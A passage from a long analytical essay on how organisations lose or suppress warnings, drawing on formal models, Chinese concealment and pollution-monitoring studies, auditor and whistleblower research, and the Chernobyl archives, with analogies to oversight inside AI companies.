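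Repression makes the problem worse over time. It reduces the chance that anyone will challenge the ruler, but a ruler who has jailed his opponents can expect harsher treatment if he falls. He then cares more about loyalty and accepts worse advice. Egorov and Sonin list decisions that fit this account, such as Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. They picked these decisions because the results were bad, so the list illustrates the theory but doesn't test it. They mention an exception, the Spanish dictator Francisco Franco, whose technocrats introduced successful economic reforms in the late 1950s.

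If the head of an AI company has hidden serious risks, exposure could bring prosecution or ruin, and the more he has hidden, the more he has to lose. He would therefore come to prefer colleagues who keep quiet over colleagues who understand the danger.

### Losses along the chain of command

Most warnings pass through several people before they reach a leader, and they can get lost even if nobody suppresses very much. Gordon Tullock, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), and Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), described how small distortions accumulate on the way. Each official has to shorten what comes from below, and Downs argued that officials tend to stress whatever makes them look good and play down the rest.

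If each of five levels passes on 80% of the alarms it receives, only 33% reach the top (0.8⁵). Removing three of the levels would raise this to 64%. With all five in place, each would have to pass on about 98% for 90% to reach the top.

Separate chains also help. If three chains of five levels each watch for the same danger and fail independently, the chance that at least one delivers the alarm is 70% (1 − 0.67³). This is the arithmetic behind Dimitrov's argument for overlapping channels. But if all three report to a chief of staff who keeps half of all subjects from the leader, the chance falls to 35%, barely above the 33% for a single chain with no gatekeeper.

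The 80% figure is only an illustration, and real officials do not treat every message alike. Levitt and Snyder thought bad news travels upwards least well, though they called the evidence anecdotal. One of their examples is the British bank Barings, which collapsed after trading losses that an early warning might have prevented.

### What a leader can infer from silence

A leader who hears no alarm still learns something, but how much depends on how often the channel loses true alarms. If we ignore false alarms, the leader can use the formula that Gehlbach and colleagues applied to shows of support, where *p* is the chance that there is no danger and *q* is the share of true alarms that get lost. The table shows the results for a danger the leader initially thought 20% likely.

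| Channel | True alarms that arrive | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of five levels | 33% | 14% |
| Three independent chains | 70% | 7% |
| Three chains with a shared gatekeeper | 35% | 14% |
| A channel that delivers nine alarms in ten | 90% | 2% |

Silence from a single reporting chain should give a leader little comfort. The worst mistake is to misjudge how reliably the chain passes on bad news. A leader who believes he hears about 90% of dangers, but actually hears about 33%, will think a danger about one-sixth as likely as it is when he hears nothing. He could estimate the true rate by planting faults at the bottom of the organisation and counting how many are reported to him, provided that managers cannot tell the planted faults from real ones.

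### What secrecy adds

Secrecy leaves fewer people who can check a claim. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models like Crawford and Sobel's, in which people can say anything, from models in which they can withhold information but cannot lie, because the listener can verify what they say. If a director can check every test result, the team with the best result will show it. The team with the next best will then show its own, so that the director doesn't assume something worse, and this continues until only the worst result is hidden, which the director can infer from that team's silence. The submarine safety program's rule that missing evidence means no approval relies on the same reasoning. This reasoning works only if the director knows which results ought to exist and has someone who can verify them. In public research, a rival laboratory can often repeat an experiment,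 but in a secret program the director may have only the word of the team that ran it.

Secret programs also divide their staff into compartments, so that no single spy or leaker can reveal everything. This can hide a pattern. Suppose five teams each see a model misbehave once, the incidents are independent, and each is twice as likely if the model has a serious fault as if it doesn't. A team that began by thinking a fault 5% likely should raise its estimate to about 10% after its own incident, which may not seem worth a report. Someone who knew of all five incidents should raise it to about 63%.

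Staff in a secret organisation can also start risky work that nobody above them sees. In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky (2024) modelled why secretive agencies sometimes produce radical inventions such as the reconnaissance satellite. In the model, a researcher whose idea requires a controversial pilot study can ask her manager for permission or run the study unseen. Whoever authorises a controversial step bears the full political consequences, while the other person bears only a fraction of them, because in a secret agency a manager can plausibly say that he did not know.

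Suppose the pilot has a 30% chance of producing an invention worth 20 each to the researcher and the manager. Whoever authorises the pilot loses 4, whoever authorises deployment loses 10, and the other person loses a fifth as much each time. If the researcher asks for permission, the manager expects 0.3 × (20 − 10) − 4 = −1 and refuses. If she runs the pilot in secret, she expects 0.3 × (20 − 2) − 4 = 1.4, because the manager would be the one to authorise deployment. He also gains, expecting 0.3 × (20 − 10) − 0.8 = 2.2 from a pilot he would have refused to authorise.

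The leader also gains by not looking. In Joseph and Poznansky's model, the manager can inspect the work perfectly and free of charge, but he declines. If he inspected it, he would have to either stop the project and receive nothing or approve it and bear the full cost of the pilot. This can happen even when the researcher and the manager have identical preferences. In the other models, subordinates cause the loss of information, whereas in this one the leader prefers not to be told.

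Joseph and Poznansky illustrate this with MKULTRA, a CIA mind-control program. In April 1953, CIA director Allen Dulles authorised Sidney Gottlieb to set it up, and Gottlieb secretly tested LSD on people who had not volunteered. Dulles and other managers had given him broad authority but did not know the program's controversial details. Outside auditors were little help. A senior official of Congress's audit office said in 2001 that the office had not actively audited the CIA since the early 1960s.

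A researcher who works unseen can also fake her results. In the model, she is fully honest only if her small share of the harm from a bad deployment matters as much to her as the full harm does to the manager. If her share is one-fifth, she must care about that harm five times as much as he does. Joseph and Poznansky call such people "unscrupulous patriots" because they tolerate ugly research but dread a harmful product. A manager can still trust a researcher who cares less if the results that would tempt her to lie are rare.

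Joseph and Poznansky's account is partly a defence of secrecy, because secrecy lets valuable ideas survive when a cautious manager would have rejected them. But the pilot study in their model can only embarrass people, whereas an unseen AI training run might do lasting damage before anyone decided whether to deploy the system. More inspectors would not help if the leader preferred not to read their reports, so he would have to answer for what he chose not to know. If the person who did not authorise a step bore four-fifths of its cost instead of one-fifth, secret work would leave both the manager and the researcher in the example worse off. Congress could write such rules for American agencies, but Joseph and Poznansky argue that it may hold back because it wants the inventions too, and because closer oversight could expose secrets to foreign rivals.

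### Paying for bad news

Leaders could reward people who report bad news. Levitt and Snyder modeled the drawbacks of doing this. In their model, a worker decides how hard to work on a project and then privately learns how likely it is to succeed. The worker reports to the boss, who decides whether to cancel the project.

Suppose success earns the worker a bonus of 100 and failure earns nothing. A worker who puts the chance of success at 30% expects to earn 30 by keeping quiet. The boss must therefore pay at least 30 for a warning that leads her to cancel. But a worker who has been lazy is more likely to have a failing project, and he can now collect 30 for saying so. The boss has to accept less effort or raise the bonus for success.

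Warnings about unlikely disasters cost the most. If a worker sees a 10% chance that the project will end in disaster, he can expect to earn 90% of his bonus by keeping quiet, so the reward for a warning must be at least that large. An ordinary firm might do without that warning. The leaders of an AI program would need to hear about a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, and would have to pay that much for the warning unless their staff feared the catastrophe enough to speak up anyway.

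The boss doesn't have to pay the worker extra for honesty if she can respond to a warning without affecting the outcome, for example by making an investment that pays off if the project fails. She can still judge the worker by how the project turns out. Halting a training run removes that evidence, because nobody will find out whether the system would have been safe. Levitt and Snyder find that the boss does best to commit in advance to continuing some projects on which she expects to lose money. A film studio can survive a few more failed films, but no leader should promise to continue with a system that is probably dangerous. If the boss cannot make such commitments, asking for early warnings may weaken the worker's effort so much that she stops asking.

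**

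## How much do officials hide, and what changes when outsiders watch?

Formal models predict that subordinates will hold back news that would hurt them, but not how much they will hold back. To measure that, a researcher has to compare what officials knew with what they told their superiors, and usually only the officials can do that. A leak made the comparison possible for one Chinese prefecture, a unit of government between the county and the province. In December 2014 someone published a large collection of emails from the prefecture's propaganda department, and Pan and Chen (2018) analysed them in *Concealing Corruption*.

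### Complaints that never reached the province

The department searched the internet for residents' complaints and wrote reports on them. Some reports stayed inside the prefecture and others went to the provincial authorities above it. Pan and Chen found 643 reports from 2012 to 2014 and focused on January to November 2014, the period with the most emails. In those months the department collected 1,412 distinct complaints and sent 590 of them to the province.

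| Whom the complaint accused of wrongdoing | Complaints collected | Sent to the province | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prefecture's own government | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| All complaints, including those about other matters | 1,412 | 590 | 42% |

Accusations against the prefecture itself, such as embezzlement or violence, were about half as likely to reach the province as other complaints. The gap was still 21 percentage points after Pan and Chen allowed for other explanations, such as how many people an issue affected, whether the writer had first-hand knowledge and whether the province was responsible for solving the problem. Prefecture leaders seem to have protected their associates too. The department held back more accusations against counties where at least two prefecture leaders had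 been born or had worked. This evidence is weaker, because the difference is significant only at the 10% level after the same adjustments.

Provincial officials learned that residents of one county had accused a police chief of torturing suspects, but not that residents of another county had accused officers of beating people for amusement outside a building where officials were holding a conference on social stability.

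The department also filtered by tone and scale. It was 46 percentage points less likely to forward a complaint to superiors if it affected several households rather than one, and 51 points more likely to forward the most mildly worded complaints than the angriest. Only 20 of all the monitoring reports described the public mood as negative, and each softened the word, for example to "tending toward the negative". An official in the provincial capital would therefore have read mostly polite complaints about small problems.

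The concealment was fairly safe because none of these reports had to contain a lie. An inspector can compare an invented figure with the true one, but any summary leaves things out, so a department that forwards four complaints in ten can say the missing ones seemed minor. The department's superiors graded it partly on how many complaints it collected and how regularly it reported, so it could score well while leaving out the worst. The party's discipline inspectors could punish it for this, but Pan and Chen think the risk was low. The department's head also depended on the prefecture's leaders for promotion, even though he was meant to report their misconduct. An AI safety team could hide problems in the same way by sending its director forty accurate incident reports and leaving out the two that would embarrass the head of the team.

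The province could have found the missing complaints itself, because 84% of the complaints were on websites that the prefecture did not run and could not delete posts from. Prefecture officials kept withholding complaints anyway, and Pan and Chen infer from this that the province was not looking. Making complaints public was therefore not enough to inform provincial leaders, and somebody also had to search through them and pass on the worst.

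Pan and Chen had no record of meetings and phone calls, where prefecture officials may have been franker, and nobody checked whether the accusations were true. The prefecture may also have been unusual in that its leaders could still hope for a more senior party post, while the province's leaders already held posts that were senior for their level. The prefecture's leaders therefore had more to gain by hiding scandals than the province's leaders had by finding them. But Pan and Chen found the same pattern of ambition in 45 of the 54 other prefectures they sampled.

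### Going over an official's head

Citizens can try to press a reluctant official by threatening to tell his superiors. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, tested this tactic by posting requests on the official web forums of 2,103 Chinese counties. Every request asked for help getting a minimum income benefit. Some contained nothing else, while others added a threat to report the county to higher levels of government, a vague threat of collective action, or a statement that the writer was a loyal, long-standing party member. The researchers assigned the versions at random and checked for replies after 10 and 20 working days.

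About a third of counties answered the plain request. Threats to complain to superiors and threats to protest each raised that share by 8 to 10 percentage points, while party loyalty made no difference on average. Fear of superiors therefore makes local officials more attentive, as defenders of internal channels would expect. But fear of protest worked about as well, and it also made officials more likely to answer publicly.

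Most counties ignored the request even when it came with a threat. Replying was also easy, since a reply contained only information and committed the county to nothing. Chen and colleagues chose welfare partly because questions about it are common on these forums and would not arouse suspicion. Counties might have responded very differently to an accusation of corruption.

### False figures

When superiors require a number, officials who want to hide bad results have to falsify it rather than leave it out. In 2004 the Chinese government began setting each province annual limits on accidental deaths, known as "death ceilings". Officials in a province that exceeded its ceilings would find it harder to win promotion. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) compared the deaths that provinces reported with their ceilings. In every category of accident, many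 provinces reported totals just below the ceiling and few reported totals just above it.

Real accidents would not cluster this way. A province near its limit might shut a few dangerous mines in December, but that would hardly produce so clean a break in every category. Reported deaths fell further in provinces that also tied city officials' careers to safety. Workplaces there may have become safer, or more officials may have had a reason to hide deaths, and we can't tell which from the reported totals alone. A leader who punishes people for exceeding a number will probably get some real safety improvements and some false reports, and will find it hard to tell them apart.

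Air pollution data offer a better measure of the falsification, because the government later took the reporting away from local officials. City environmental bureaus used to collect readings and send them to the central government, which did not validate them. The bureaus could leave out the dirtiest hours or write down a lower figure. From 2012 the government connected the monitors to a system that transmitted readings automatically. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compared readings from just before and just after the change at 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities. It used readings of PM10, airborne particles no more than 10 micrometres across, because the equipment for measuring these stayed the same.

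Reported PM10 jumped by 35% when the automatic system started, and it stayed higher. Satellite measurements of haze showed no such jump, so the air had not become dirtier. *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), the American Economic Association's summary of the published version, gives an average increase of about 30%. The increase was statistically significant in 33 cities. Poorer and more polluted cities under-reported the most, so the central government had the worst information about the places where it most needed to act.

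The government could bypass local officials without first making them more honest, and it could compare neighbouring stations and investigate any that disagreed. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to repair an internal channel. But the public received the new readings at the same time as the central government, so Greenstone and colleagues could not show that confidential readings would have stayed as accurate.

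Outsiders also helped bring about the new system. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings of finer particles (PM2.5), which Chinese official statistics did not yet include. The embassy's readings were more detailed than the official figures and typically looked worse. Many people stopped trusting the official figures, and celebrities posted pollution readings online. The government revised its standards in 2012 and began to monitor PM2.5 itself. It had the technical means to do so earlier, but according to Greenstone and colleagues it acted to meet public demand and win back trust.

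The false figures misled residents as well as leaders. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply once automatic monitoring began. The government was also telling people more about pollution at the time, so the new readings may not have caused the whole increase. Still, many residents had probably been protecting themselves less than they would have if they had known how polluted the air was.

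### Who pays the auditor

When an outsider takes the measurement, the result depends on whom the outsider has to please. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the state regulator. Auditors need technical qualifications and can lose their licences for submitting inaccurate reports, and a plant must change its auditor after three years. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and some could buy an audit for about $200 to $300, often less than proper readings would have cost.

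Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants. Half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover real measurements.
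- They sent independent technicians to repeat a random sample of readings without notice.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less suspicion than very low ones. The reforms cut false passes by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same period reported more truthfully on plants in the reformed one, so the difference did not come from hiring more honest people. Plants in the reformed system then reduced their pollution, especially those that had polluted most, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

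The auditors reported to a regulator, not to newspapers, so publicity cannot explain why they became more honest. This supports the view that a confidential channel can work if its inspectors do not depend on the people they inspect. But the reform also made the auditors more like cleared outsiders, because they had previously had the incentives of employees even though they came from separate firms.

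Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed, although they have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. The reform also needed a regulator willing to punish violators. Gujarat's regulator did so quite often when it had evidence, but it had long considered the audits useless and barely reviewed them. An organisation can therefore keep paying for inspections for years after everyone involved has stopped believing them.

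### When outsiders publish what they find

Chinese law requires cities to publish information about pollution, such as the names of firms that break emission limits. Many cities comply poorly. The Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs, a Chinese non-profit founded by a former investigative reporter, scores cities from 0 to 100 on how well they comply. A score of 60 means a city does everything the law requires, and the other 40 points are for making the information easy to use.

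*Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates* (Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment using these scores. The researchers scored 50 cities that nobody had rated before and published the results for 25 of them, chosen at random. The other 25 did not know they were being scored. Both groups began at about 40 points. The publicly rated cities reached 48.8 after one year and 53.4 after two, while the others reached 41.5 and 46.3, a difference of about 7 points each year. About half of the publicly rated cities' two-year improvement would have happened anyway, because the central government was pressing all cities to disclose more.

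Anderson and colleagues think the ratings worked mainly by making it easier for higher levels of government to see who was breaking the rules, rather than by making the public angry. They found little increase in social media posts or news coverage about pollution in the rated cities, and only weak signs that more people complained to the authorities. Scoring one city took about a week of one person's work, which the non-profit in effect did for the central government. The interviews only partly support this explanation, because just five of the ten officials interviewed in rated cities knew about the ratings.

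Anderson and colleagues chose cities that they expected to respond, so ratings would probably have less effect elsewhere. They also measured whether cities published information, which is easier to change than pollution. VoxDev's later account of the research, *Air pollution in China*, reports that official inspections rose by 90% in the rated cities and that pollution fell. Online searches about pollution again did not rise. *Informal regulation by nongovernmental organizations enhances corporate compliance* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a separate nationwide trial in which publicly traded polluters also disclosed more when a non-governmental group monitored them.

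The central government tolerated this scrutiny because it was aimed at local officials and did not lead to protests. One local group that used the same scoring method had to drop a plan for thousands of volunteers to test rural drinking water, because the government considered the subject too sensitive. A local government sued another group to stop its ratings, but the provincial environmental bureau encouraged the group to continue because the bureau wanted to know what its subordinates were hiding.

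These ratings combined new information with publicity. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that separates the two. China automatically collects hourly emissions data from 24,620 major polluting plants, which both regulators and the public can see. More than a third of the monitored firms still broke the limits in 2019. Over eight months, volunteers working with the researchers complained nearly 3,000 times, whenever a plant in a treatment group exceeded its limits. Some complained privately to the regulator or the firm, and others posted essentially the same complaint publicly on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform.

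Public complaints reduced violations by more than 60% compared with plants that drew no complaints. Private complaints brought only modest improvements. The researchers also added ten "likes" and shares to some of the Weibo posts, which would otherwise have received fewer than one on average. Regulators then became 40% more likely to reply and almost 65% more likely to inspect the plant. They showed no sign of neglecting other plants to do so.

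This is probably the strongest experimental evidence against relying on internal channels alone. The regulators already had accurate data showing that a plant was over the limit, and they didn't have much reason to doubt it, but too often they did not act. A few strangers pressing a button made a difference, whereas a better confidential report would not have fixed the problem.

The result may not fully apply to a leader's own channels. A private message from an ordinary citizen has little authority, and a regulator might respond much faster to a confidential order from a minister. The violations were also routine, and a leader who sees a serious danger to himself has a stronger motive to act than a local regulator dealing with one more polluting factory. The experiment does show that a private warning can have a very different effect from a public one containing the same facts.

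All of these studies concern subordinates and the superiors who might want to catch them, which resembles the case of an AI director who wants to know what the managers are hiding. None of them tests what happens when the person at the top would rather not know, because the Chinese government did not invite ratings of its own top leaders.

### What company records show

Large companies have hotlines on which employees can report misconduct, often anonymously. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses the records of a firm that runs hotlines for many American companies. Companies whose employees used the hotline more went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay less to settle them, though a manager might take a busy hotline as a sign of trouble. An increase of one standard deviation in reports, a moderately large difference between companies,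 was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years. Dimitrov's Bulgarian administrator similarly worried when complaints became rare.

This is the best large-scale evidence that internal reporting helps a company deal with problems before outsiders do. But it is a correlation, and good management could explain it. A well-run company may both encourage employees to speak up and get into less trouble for reasons unrelated to the hotline. Many of the reports also concern ordinary personnel matters, such as a dispute with one supervisor, which managers can resolve without threatening the company's main business.

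Internal channels look weaker when the wrongdoing involves the company's leaders. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. No single group exposed most of them. Employees exposed 17%, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market, 7%. Employees and auditors together exposed about a quarter of the cases. If companies had been able to shut out everyone else, one of those two groups would have had to find the rest.

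That calculation underestimates insiders, because an employee who knew that nobody outside would find the fraud might have tried harder to report it. But employees had good reason to keep quiet. Of the employee whistleblowers whose names became known, 82% said they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Money made a difference, as employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where they can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Similarly, in Levitt and Snyder's model, a boss has to pay employees to report bad news.

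Most employees who take a warning outside seem to have tried an internal channel first. The SEC rewards people whose information leads to large penalties. According to its annual reports, about 80% of rewarded employees had first raised the matter internally or understood that their superiors already knew. Companies therefore had an early chance to deal with most of these violations, but they either did not believe the warning or did not act on it well enough to satisfy the person who gave it.

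### Successful warnings leave no public trace

The SEC's figure can easily mislead because it leaves out employees whose companies fixed the problems they reported. Suppose 1,000 employees of one company report wrongdoing internally and managers fix 950 of the problems. Of the other 50 employees, 40 go to the SEC, as do ten colleagues who never reported internally. At a second company, 1,000 employees report internally and managers fix only 50 of the problems. Of the other 950 employees, 760 go to the SEC, as do 190 colleagues who never reported internally. At both companies, 80% of the people who went to the SEC had first reported internally, even though the first company fixed 95% of the problems reported to it and the second fixed 5%.

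Histories of disasters have this bias too. After a reactor explodes or a bank collapses, investigators look for ignored memos and usually find some. But if a director reads a memo and quietly cancels a test, nobody investigates, and a secret program may leave no record that outsiders will ever see. Known cases therefore overstate how often internal warnings fail, and nobody can say by how much without also counting the successes. Pan and Chen could count both the complaints that officials passed to their superiors and those they did not, but only because someone had leaked the emails. Duflo and colleagues could do something similar because they sent technicians to repeat the measurements.

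Some failures also go unnoticed. Leaders who ignore a correct warning and get lucky may remember it as a false alarm. Outside scrutiny misses much too. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. They based this on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, which forced its clients to hire new auditors and exposed them to much closer inspection than usual. If journalists, regulators and investors together miss about two frauds in three in a fairly open economy, a leader can reasonably ask how much warning he would lose by keeping them out. That depends on whether outsiders catch the same frauds as his own staff or different ones, which the estimate does not cover.

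### Pollution is easier to measure than a new danger

Researchers could measure concealment in these studies because they could compare the reports with independent evidence. A second technician can measure emissions from the same chimney, and a satellite can photograph the same haze. Fraud is harder to detect, but it eventually comes out when the reported money is missing from a bank account. In each case, people had agreed beforehand on what counted as a violation.

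Advanced AI systems have no such standard yet, so a manager who wants to play down a danger does not need to falsify a reading. He can describe an engineer's worry as one opinion among several, or leave it out of a summary as easily as the Chinese prefecture left out an angry complaint. Filtering could therefore be worse for a new technical danger than the 29% rate of false passes in Gujarat or the 35% jump in China's pollution figures suggests.

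The benefits of outside scrutiny may shrink for the same reason. The Chinese non-profit could score a city in a week because it had a checklist drawn from published law, and a volunteer could complain about a plant because the limit was published online. Without a checklist, an outsider examining an unfamiliar technology needs expertise and time, and may need access to the machine itself. Nobody has yet run an experiment like the one in Gujarat on a danger inspectors did not know how to measure.

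## What became of the warnings before Chernobyl?

Without an experiment, the next best evidence is a disaster that left good internal records. Reactor 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test on 26 April 1986. Soviet officials had been writing secret warnings about the station since 1973. Many of these papers are now public, so we can trace a warning from one official to the next and see where it stopped.

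The Ministry of Power and Electrification, or energy ministry, built and ran the Chernobyl station. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, whose name concealed the nuclear weapons program, supplied the reactor's design. The KGB, the state security service, answered to neither ministry. Tykhyy's *From Archives of VUChK-GPU-NKVD-KGB*, a summary of 121 KGB papers, describes officers who could check one source against another and report to party leaders without flattery. This looks much like the overlapping system that Dimitrov credits with keeping communist leaders informed.

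The main technical source is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also called INSAG-7, by the safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It reprints a 1991 report in which a Soviet commission led by N. A. Shteynberg compared the reactor's design files with the safety rules of the time.

### The building site

The KGB watched the station from the start of construction. In *Memo Report from the Head of the KGB Administration*, its regional head, Fesenko (1973), told the party secretary of the Kiev region that builders had made the slab under a reactor with steel about a fifth weaker than the design required, and that somebody had then altered the drawings to match.

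By 1978 the reports were longer and angrier. *Information about Violations in the Construction of the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station* (Klockko, 1978), written by the KGB's man in Chernobyl district, drew on more than a dozen informants. Columns in the second unit stood up to 100 millimetres out of place, and some concrete slabs rested on 2 centimetres of beam or less instead of 5 or 6. Klockko warned that the structure could collapse. He wrote that the site's managers had heard about the defects several times and were trying to hide them from inspectors, because they cared only about finishing sooner. A commission of experts, formed at the KGB's suggestion, had confirmed the facts.

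Two months later, the KGB's chairman passed the warning to the party's Central Committee. In *Construction Flaws at the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant*, dated 21 February, Andropov (1979) wrote that faulty work on the second unit "could lead to mishaps and accidents". He kept Klockko's measurements, including the 3,366 working days lost to injuries, and named two managers who had permitted violations. But he left out the risk of collapse and the earlier warnings that the managers had ignored, so the Central Committee could not tell that milder remedies had already failed. He ended by saying that the letter was for the committee's information, and made no request.

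The Central Committee responded by instructing the energy minister to form a commission under one of his own deputies, and the commission visited the station on 5 and 6 March. Ten days later another deputy minister reported that builders had departed from the design in places, that engineers had found a solution in each case, and that nothing prevented the station from operating. The heading and building descriptions in his letter refer to the first unit, although Andropov had complained about the second. This may have been a clerical slip, because the Central Committee's note lists the pillars, wall panels and crane tracks that Andropov had mentioned. An official signed that note on 23 March, thirty days after the KGB's letter, and closed the file.

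People had noticed these flaws and reported them, and the Central Committee had taken the reports seriously enough to order a check. The channel was weakest at the third stage, belief, because the accused ministry decided how serious the accusation was. Its leaders were also to supervise the repairs. The polluting plants in Gujarat had a similar influence over how they were judged when they chose their own auditors.

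The warning did lead builders to make some of the repairs and the ministry to order stricter checks at every nuclear site under construction. The explosion seven years later happened in a different unit and had nothing to do with the crooked pillars in the second unit.

### What the KGB's informants could see

The KGB reported on how the reactors were running as well as on the concrete. By October 1981 it had counted 29 emergency shutdowns at Chernobyl in about four years, and staff had caused only eight of them. It blamed unreliable control equipment and complained that the responsible organisations had heard about the problem several times but had not solved it.

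In September 1982 a fuel channel in reactor 1 burst. The next day the regional KGB head reported that the accident had caused no serious contamination inside the plant (Vakulenko, 1982, *Report of KGB's Governance about the Emergency Stop*). Other KGB reports corrected him within days. By the end of October the head of the Ukrainian KGB had two conflicting assessments. The nuclear industry's commission thought the public needed no protection, while scientists from the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences had found radioactive particles near a village five kilometres away and thought such particles could kill. Tykhyy records that a similar report went to Ukraine's party leader in November, with the reassurance that nobody was panicking. This counts in favour of the internal channel, which delivered a dissenting scientific opinion that the industry would presumably have preferred to keep quiet.

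The frankest document is a May 1983 memo by Samoilov, a KGB officer in Moscow. *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations* (Samoilov, 1983) described the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl stations as the most dangerous to keep using. All three had RBMK reactors, a large Soviet type in which water boils in more than 1,600 separate channels running through a block of graphite. In a passage that someone underlined, Samoilov gave two reasons: the older units had no emergency system for flooding the core if a main pipe burst, and adding a protective shell around an RBMK was impractical.

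The memo has no named recipient. Ukraine's security service, quoted by the news site Rappler, says the leadership in Moscow received this information in 1983. If so, it reached a government led by Andropov himself, who had become Soviet leader in November 1982.

More warnings followed in 1984. *Information about an Interview with Trusted Individual "Zh. V.A."* (Nikifiorov, 1984) records a nuclear specialist's account of faulty pipe joints in Chernobyl's first two reactors. The specialist still thought the country had to keep making RBMKs because it lacked the factories to make enough of the alternative. In August, Colonel Turko asked the KGB office near the station for an analysis of the parts of reactors 1 and 2 most likely to cause an accident (*Report from Colonel M.A. Turko*, 1984). That month the KGB also formally warned the station's managers about several design faults, but by October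 the managers had not taken the necessary measures.

The same channel could work well on a simpler problem. In February 1986, two months before the explosion, the KGB reported that builders of the fifth unit had used concrete with stones so large that it could not fill the gaps in the steel reinforcement. Somebody had caught the mistake in time, and the builders had to replace hundreds of square metres.

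None of these papers mentions the fault in the control rods. The KGB could pass on only what its informants understood and thought worth mentioning. Dozens of people on a building site can see a crooked pillar, and any reactor engineer knows whether a reactor has a protective shell. But finding the rod fault required measuring how the reactor responded as individual rods moved, and the few specialists who had done so were writing to one another.

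### How the emergency button could raise the power

A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them in slows the reaction. Water also absorbs some neutrons. When water in an RBMK boiled into steam, it absorbed fewer, and under some conditions the reaction sped up, making more heat and more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient.

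Most of the rods had a length of graphite hanging beneath them. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, and it kept water out of the channel after operators had pulled the rod up. With a rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When an operator pressed the emergency button, the rod started down and the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. For a few seconds, the lower part of the core had less to absorb its neutrons, because the absorbing part of the rod was still near the top. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

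This rarely mattered in normal operation, because operators left some rods partly inserted, and those began to slow the reaction as soon as they moved. Soviet engineers measured this reserve in rods' worth of absorption still in the core. The Shteynberg commission cited research done after the accident on how the emergency button would work at different reserves. With about 30 rods' worth, it slowed the reaction strongly. With 15, it had only a weak effect in the first six seconds, and with 7, it sped up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

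On the night of the test, the reserve was between six and eight rods, according to the Politburo's notes of 3 July 1986. The operators had also let the power fall far below the planned level, and the core had become unstable. Thirty-six seconds after the test began, someone gave the command to shut the reactor down, and it exploded about six seconds later.

The IAEA group thought the rods were probably a decisive factor, but it did not claim to know what started the surge. A failed pump or a burst channel could have set off almost the same accident. The group still thought the operators had acted badly, above all by changing the test on the spot when the reactor was plainly not in the state they had planned for.

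### Leningrad, 1975

The first RBMK started up near Leningrad in 1973, and it had a serious accident two years later. Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024) reconstruct it in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, mostly from participants' memoirs. On the night of 30 November 1975 an operator disconnected the wrong turbine, and the reactor shut down. A reactor that has just stopped builds up xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons and makes restarting difficult. The shift workers were under pressure to produce electricity and did not want to lose their bonus, so they pulled out nearly all the control rods to restart the reactor. Only one region of the core restarted. It overheated, a fuel channel burst, and radioactive material escaped into the surroundings.

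The weapons ministry owned this station, investigated the accident itself, and announced that the channel had a manufacturing defect. The energy ministry was about to start the same type of reactor at Kursk and Chernobyl, but its staff could not take part in the inquiry or read its papers. Vitaly Borets, a trainee from Chernobyl, went to the control room the next day but could not see the shift log, because the director had forbidden his staff to share it with energy ministry staff. That same day, 1 December, the government approved the design of Chernobyl's third and fourth reactors.

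The insiders learned from the accident. The designers added control rods and automatic controls, and set a minimum reserve of 15 rods. In 1976 the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific adviser, argued for an additional, faster shutdown system, but nobody installed one until after 1986.

Chernobyl's staff received that rule without an explanation. The station's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, told the Politburo in July 1986 that he had not known why the 15-rod limit existed. Nor had his staff known about a similar accident at Leningrad. The operators thought the reserve was meant to help them spread power evenly through the core, so on the night of the test they could regard breaking the limit as inconvenient rather than unsafe.

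The Leningrad warning was the clearest failure at the second stage, caused by secrecy between two ministries of the same government. A full account of the Leningrad accident would have taught Chernobyl's operators not to run the reactor with too few control rods inserted, though it might not have taught them to distrust the emergency shutdown button.
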